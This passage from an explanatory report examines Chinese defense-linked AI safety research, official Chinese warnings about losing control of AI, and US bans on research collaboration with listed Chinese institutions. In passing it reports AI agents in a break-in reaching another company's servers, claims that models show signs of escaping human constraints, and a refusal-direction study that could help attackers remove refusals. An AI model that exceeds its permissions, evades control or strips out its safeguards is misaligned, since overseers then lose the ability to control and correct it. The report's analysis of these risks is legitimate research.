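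A commentary by Zhong Yan on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, drew a similar lesson from the OpenAI break-in (*谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, 2026). Zhong wrote that even if everything an AI says were guaranteed to be safe, what it eventually does might not be, because it can combine hundreds or thousands of small actions in ways its designers never imagined. Zhong concluded that people must think carefully about an AI's goals, permissions and limits.

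### Access, secrecy and weapons

Defense researchers may also lack access to the most capable models. American companies keep the weights of their best models private and are unlikely to let a PLA laboratory study them.

Chinese companies have made it easier for outside researchers to work on strong models by releasing theirs. *从技术变革到全球治理* (Zhou Li, 2026) lists Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 as strong models that universities and research institutes can download and run on their own servers. Kimi K3 came fourth overall in one independent ranking of 189 models. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. That much hardware is expensive for a professor, but a large laboratory can manage it.

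Researchers who have a model's weights can compute gradients, plant and look for backdoors, and study the model's internal workings. They cannot tell from the weights how the company trained the model or what it rewarded. The successful teams in Anthropic's auditing exercise had the training data as well as the weights. A researcher who wants to know why a model developed a bad behavior may therefore need to work inside the company or train a model from scratch.

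Secrecy is a bigger problem. If a military laboratory discovers a good way to detect hidden behavior and classifies the method, civilian developers can't use it and outsiders can't check whether it works. Openly published work, such as NUDT's jailbreak paper, avoids this problem.

Civilian developers also disclose little. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 of 857 models from leading Chinese companies, according to China Economic Review. But outsiders can download many of those companies' models and test them, which they can't do with a classified drone controller.

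Better robustness can also make weapons more usable, which can increase the total number of mistakes even though each use is safer. Suppose a targeting model mistakes 5% of civilian trucks for military ones, and commanders trust it so little that it assesses only 100 civilian trucks a year, making five mistakes. If engineers reduce the error rate to 1% and commanders then use it to assess 2,000 civilian trucks a year, it makes 20 mistakes.

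The reply to the objection is that reliability is still worth having, since a commander without the model may make more mistakes than one who uses it. The objection also applies to alignment, because a model that faithfully pursues its operator's goals is safer in one sense but also a better weapon. It is therefore a reason to ask what limits an army puts on its systems, but it doesn't show that robustness research is useless for alignment.

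### Where the frontier safety work happens

*The State of AI Safety in China* identified 11 key research groups in 2024, mostly at universities and mostly in Beijing and Shanghai. They include teams at Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, Shanghai AI Lab, ByteDance and Microsoft Research Asia. None of the groups named belongs to the PLA. The report excluded autonomous weapons and counted only groups with a senior researcher who had at least three papers on frontier safety, so it would have missed a military laboratory that published only one such paper or worked in secret.

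Concordia AI's list of the founding members of CnAISDA, China's AI safety network, also includes no PLA institutions. The members are two universities, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, three state-backed laboratories and two government think tanks. One of the think tanks, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has an arm that offers testing services to the military industry and helps turn military-civilian inventions into products, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. Because the center has little connection with AI, they suspect that it joined to provide administrative support or to speak for industry.

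The network's members test models separately, and the network itself does not appear to test any. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a round of tests by CAICT, the other think tank. Companies register their models, and those that pass get certificates. Like the Seven Sons universities, CAICT comes under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

The defense universities contribute a little to this research. Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, worked with City University of Hong Kong and Microsoft on a 2025 paper about what happens inside a language model when it refuses a request. Concordia AI reports that the researchers found one main internal direction that controls refusal and several smaller ones related to things like role-play. The work could help developers strengthen refusals or help attackers remove them.

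PLA institutions therefore have a mainly peripheral role in the open research, through papers such as NUDT's on jailbreaks. Defense and frontier safety are also less separate across institutions than across projects, because Tsinghua is the center of China's AI safety network and also receives military money.

### Official concern about losing control

Chinese officials have used the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" AI for years. Matt Sheehan, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks they originally meant national security and China's own control over the technology. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), he traces the phrase's other meaning, human control over AI, to scientists. In a 2021 paper, Wen Gao, then the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, and several colleagues warned that a self-improving AI would end in catastrophe unless people took sufficient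 countermeasures.

Regulators have since adopted this language. A 2024 framework prepared under China's internet regulator said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. According to The Straits Times, the 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", and repeated the point in Washington in September.

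In November the warning appeared in *Qiushi* itself. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. The essay also warned that military AI leaves commanders less time to decide, and that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. The journal's website repeated the warning about survival on November 27.

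jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same post cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that it doesn't call for slowing down. Most of the essay is about international governance, including complaints about export controls and the exclusion of developing countries.

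Other official reactions were less alarmed. When American AI leaders proposed slowing down in September, China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing might unplug a rogue AI, shut down the internet and arrest the people responsible. A government confident it can do this has less reason to pay for alignment research. But the agents in the July break-in reached another company's servers before anyone stopped them, so unplugging one system may not be enough.

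The security services seem to worry at least as much about other countries' AI as about China's own. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security. That concern is a reason to spend on cyber defense. An earlier essay from a think tank with close ties to the security authorities listed adversarial attacks and unexplainable models among the dangers of AI, but did not explicitly discuss loss of control.

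This side of the government has shown one small sign of interest in alignment. Concordia AI reports that after the 2024 framework came out, a researcher at the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, the testing body that analysts link to the Ministry of State Security, drew attention in a journal commentary to the framework's provisions on loss of human control and on aligning AI with human values. A commentary is far from a research program, and no known grant followed.

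The *Qiushi* essay calls for faster research on trustworthy AI and on tools for identifying risks, tracing software flaws and spotting deepfakes. It names no budget or defense agency and does not mention funding for alignment research. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an American nonprofit that warns about AI extinction risk, includes an official appeal to prevent machines from killing autonomously. Such an appeal could lead the PLA to fund research on human control of weapons, but there is no public evidence that it has.

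It is also unclear which body would run such a program. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* argues that neither China nor the United States has an institution with both the technical ability to assess frontier models and authority over them.

It may also be too early for the funding to be visible. The detailed public defense calls date from 2018, 2022 and 2025, before most of these statements, and a grant awarded in late 2026 might not appear in a paper's acknowledgments until 2028. If a future call from SASTIND or the Central Military Commission included a topic on hidden goals or deceptive behavior in AI agents, that would be better evidence of a change than another speech about human control.

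## How have foreign governments and universities responded?

American researchers with Pentagon grants have often published with Chinese institutions that do defense work. Since 2025, the US government has gone from discouraging such partnerships to forbidding many of them. Very little of the documented collaboration concerns attacks on AI models. The dispute is mainly about how much a ban can keep from the PLA, given that most robustness research is public, and how much useful safety work it would stop.

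### Counting joint papers

The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Fox in the Henhouse* in September 2025. Its investigators searched a database of publications from June 2023 to June 2025 and found about 1,400 papers that acknowledged Pentagon funding or support and had a Chinese partner. They then researched the partners, mostly in Chinese-language sources, and linked more than 700 of the papers to China's "defense research and industrial base".

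The second figure depends heavily on how the committee defines the defense base. Its definition covers the PLA, the Seven Sons, arms companies, defense laboratories and the security services, but also every university that SASTIND helps to run. The committee counts 58 of these universities, including large general ones such as Shanghai Jiao Tong and Sun Yat-sen. If such institutions produce about half of all Chinese research, American researchers who chose Chinese partners at random would also write about 700 of 1,400 joint papers with them.

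A joint paper that credits Pentagon funding is good evidence that American and Chinese researchers worked together, but it doesn't show that American money went to China, who contributed what, or whether the PLA gained anything. A count of such papers treats one with a single visiting scholar the same as one from the laboratory that a Duke University professor ran jointly with Northwestern Polytechnical University. Many of the grants also began before the period the committee studied, so some papers came from partnerships that started under looser rules.

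The committee has stronger evidence of military benefit in a few cases. It obtained a document, attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, that credits an American professor's 12-year partnership with helping China develop materials for advanced weapons. But that case, like many of the others, is about materials science.

The committee's case closest to AI security is a 2025 paper by researchers at Beihang, Shanghai Jiao Tong and two American universities. It deals with Markov decision processes, a standard way to model sequences of decisions with uncertain outcomes. A US Navy grant for "Attack-Resilient Mission Planning for Swarms of Autonomous Systems" supported the work. The committee sees direct uses in drones and electronic warfare, which is plausible, but the same mathematics underlies most reinforcement learning, and a grant's title describes the whole project rather than one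 paper. None of the committee's case studies is about adversarial examples, data poisoning or backdoors.

In February 2026, Stoff and colleagues published their narrower study of 45 laboratories that China designates as defense laboratories. They found nearly 1,800 papers with American co-authors from January 2019 to July 2025, of which 313 credited US federal funding. About a third of the papers involved just three laboratories, all specializing in aerospace materials. The federally funded papers covered AI among other fields, but it was apparently not a major one.

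Stoff and colleagues also calculated that at least $943.5 million in federal money supported the American side of this research. That is about $3 million for each of the 313 papers, so the total probably includes whole grants that also paid for a lot of other work. They consider it an underestimate because they couldn't find the amounts of some grants. They acknowledge that readers can tell little about the nature of a partnership from co-authorship. Two of them also supplied data or software for the House committee's count, so the two studies are not fully independent.

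### The two AI laboratories

*Shared Labs, Shared Harm*, a December 2025 report by the consulting firm Strategy Risks, examined AI research at the state-backed Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. The institute is linked to Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which founded it in 2018, and is separate from Shanghai AI Lab. According to NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025), the two labs published 11,000 papers between 2020 and August 2025, about 3,000 of them with overseas co-authors.

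The report focuses mainly on surveillance. *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025), a press release from the Human Rights Foundation, which paid for the research, highlights software that tracks people through crowds and recognizes them by their walk.

One of the papers, a 2022 collaboration with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had DARPA funding. It is about optical phase-shifting, a technique for imaging and sensing, not adversarial learning. Accounts differ on who the Chinese partner was. The foundation lists the paper under the Shanghai institute, while The Spectator Australia's *The battle to stop US universities aiding Chinese repression* (2025) attributes the work to Zhejiang Lab. The paper is evidence that Pentagon money can support joint work with a state-backed Chinese AI laboratory, but it doesn't show whether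 such money supports research on fooling models.

### From warnings to bans

The US Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to the organizations on it, but doesn't stop researchers from writing papers with them. Beihang has been on the list since 2001 and NUDT since 2015, and the Select Committee found Pentagon-funded researchers publishing with both.

In 2023 the Pentagon told its funding offices to check grant applicants for foreign influence, but it prohibited outright only participation in a "malign" foreign talent program. In the defense act for fiscal 2025, Congress banned Pentagon-funded collaboration with institutions on the "Section 1286" list, which names foreign institutions the Pentagon considers a threat to its research.

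The Pentagon lengthened the list to 130 institutions in July 2026. Most are Chinese, and the state-run China Daily complained in *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) that the list now covers some of China's most prominent universities. In August the Pentagon gave 30 American universities two weeks to review their ties with listed institutions and end any problematic ties, or risk losing funding. Harvard and MIT were among the 30, according to an unnamed official cited in Hollingsworth's *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026). The American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. The council had helped create the first list, and said most of its members had since moved away from partnerships with the institutions on it.

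By October all 30 audited universities had complied, according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026). The Pentagon counted more than 80 "termination-related actions", some of which were precautionary and involved organizations that weren't on the list. *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release from the Select Committee on the CCP, describes these as more than 80 terminated collaborations with Chinese entities. That may overstate the number of Chinese ties cut, since the list also includes Iranian and Russian institutions. Neither announcement breaks the actions down by subject, so it is unknown whether any involved AI security.

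The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, is following the Pentagon. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reported in July that the foundation was replacing case-by-case approval with a full ban on working with restricted institutions and their employees. The ban could matter more than the Pentagon's rules, because nearly 72% of the federal money in the defense-laboratory study came from the foundation.

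Congress has considered going further. In 2025, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced the SAFE Research Act, which would deny federal science funding to researchers who collaborate with certain Chinese institutions. It would also deny Pentagon funding to universities that partner with those institutions. The House passed the bill that year, but it still wasn't law in February 2026, when Stoff and colleagues urged Congress to pass it.

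In October 2026 Moolenaar was promoting another bill, the SIRA Act, which would prohibit spending federal research money on collaborations with restricted institutions. Suppose a professor has a federal grant to study robust vision models and, without using that money, writes a paper on batteries with Beihang. She could lose the grant under the SAFE Research Act but keep it under the SIRA Act as Moolenaar describes it.

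The annual defense bill could also include new restrictions, as the fiscal 2025 bill did. By mid-October, the fiscal 2027 version had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

Other countries have similar ties. Britain's research funding agency gave $13 million to a University of Bath program that named Zhejiang Lab as an international partner, according to the Human Rights Foundation. Strider's *Chinese Government Exploiting UK Universities to Advance Military Technology* (2025) counts more than 8,000 joint publications and collaborations since 2020 between British researchers and Chinese institutions linked to the military. Strider sells information about such risks, so it has an interest in finding them. Since 2024, Canada has refused federal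 grants for work that advances a listed sensitive technology, including AI, if anyone on the project is affiliated with a named institution such as NUDT or Beihang.

### Does cooperation help the PLA?

Supporters of restrictions can point out that the Pentagon funds robustness research because it expects to use the results. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) introduces a program on the security of AI in combat. A method that keeps an American drone's detector working under attack could also be used in Chinese drones.

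Opponents reply that the methods are already public. Anyone can program the Tsinghua momentum attack from its published formulas, and the military's camouflage group reused Beihang's images without any joint project. A ban on co-authorship would not have prevented either. It has also been American policy since 1985, under a presidential directive, that fundamental research should generally remain unrestricted.

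The Select Committee's best argument in reply is that a partner gets much more than the finished paper, including raw data, unpublished results and the chance to ask an expert questions. DARPA notes that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in the laboratory, with complete access to the model. An army needs to know which attacks still work on a moving vehicle in bad weather, and published papers contain little of that. Joint field tests would therefore help the PLA more than another joint paper on image classifiers.

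American researchers also learn from Chinese ones. The committee rejects the claim that both sides benefit equally, on the grounds that no comprehensive study supports it, but the committee has no such study showing that they benefit unequally. More than 700 academics signed a letter against the SAFE Research Act. The letter's organizer, the Stanford physicist Steven Kivelson, said his work on quantum matter depended on Chinese expertise and had no near-term military use. In AI, the momentum attack gave defenders everywhere a harder test for their models.

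A ban could also stop research that has little to do with weapons. Microsoft worked with Harbin Institute of Technology on a 2025 paper about how language models refuse requests. An American professor who wanted to use a federal grant for similar work with Harbin would now probably have to find another partner. Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026) cites experts who think the "steady erosion" of research ties harms both countries.

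The argument about accidents treats some help to the PLA as desirable. The crew of an American ship is safer if a Chinese drone nearby can recognize the ship correctly and turn back when its operator recalls it. American officials offered similar help to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, when they publicly described the electronic locks on their nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviets would adopt something similar.

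The strength of this argument depends on what the two sides share. A warning that detectors mistake fishing boats for warships in strong glare could prevent an accident and would make little difference in a battle, while a defense against American decoys would mostly help China fight. The argument is also unproven in AI, where no joint paper is known to have prevented a military accident.

### Lists or case-by-case review

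A blanket rule usually relies on a list of forbidden partners. Case-by-case review can also consider the topic and the funder. The two approaches can give different answers for the same project:

| Hypothetical joint project | Partner list | Case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|
| Testing public chatbots with a listed university | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| Hiding vehicles from thermal cameras with a listed university | Forbidden | Probably refused |
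| The same camouflage work with an unlisted university that has a military grant | Allowed | Probably refused, if the reviewers find the grant |
| Testing models for deception with an unlisted university | Allowed | Allowed |

Whether a blocklist works better than reviewing each project depends partly on how good the reviewers are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proposed projects would help the PLA, and that a list would block 40 of them along with 360 harmless projects, while reviewers would block 35 of them along with 60 harmless projects. The list would stop five more harmful projects but also block 300 more harmless ones, so it is better only if letting one harmful project through is more than 60 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That may be true for hypersonic missile research but seems unlikely for chatbot tests.

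According to the Select Committee, the Pentagon's reviewers have not been very good. Its funding offices didn't share their assessments, so the Army might investigate from scratch a researcher the Navy had already checked. Some reviewers couldn't see their own office's grant records, and reviewers had no standard training. Better review would take more money and time than checking a list, which a university can do in minutes.

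Lists can be incomplete and outdated. In September 2025 the Section 1286 list contained only six Chinese defense laboratories, although a US Air Force institute had identified dozens. It also still named a talent program that China had merged into another in 2019. Matches are easy to miss because Chinese laboratories go by many English names.

In practice the Pentagon combines the two. Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*, which uses the Pentagon's new official name, describes many more prohibition lists for 2026. But the department also tells its reviewers that co-authorship alone is not enough reason to refuse funding for basic research.

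Tsinghua is a hard case for any list because it is central to AI safety and also has a large military project. Listing the whole university would cut federally funded Americans off from many of the Chinese researchers who study frontier risks. Leaving it off would allow those Americans to work with the military-funded team. A reviewer could separate the two, but would need to know who funds each project, which Chinese researchers don't always disclose.
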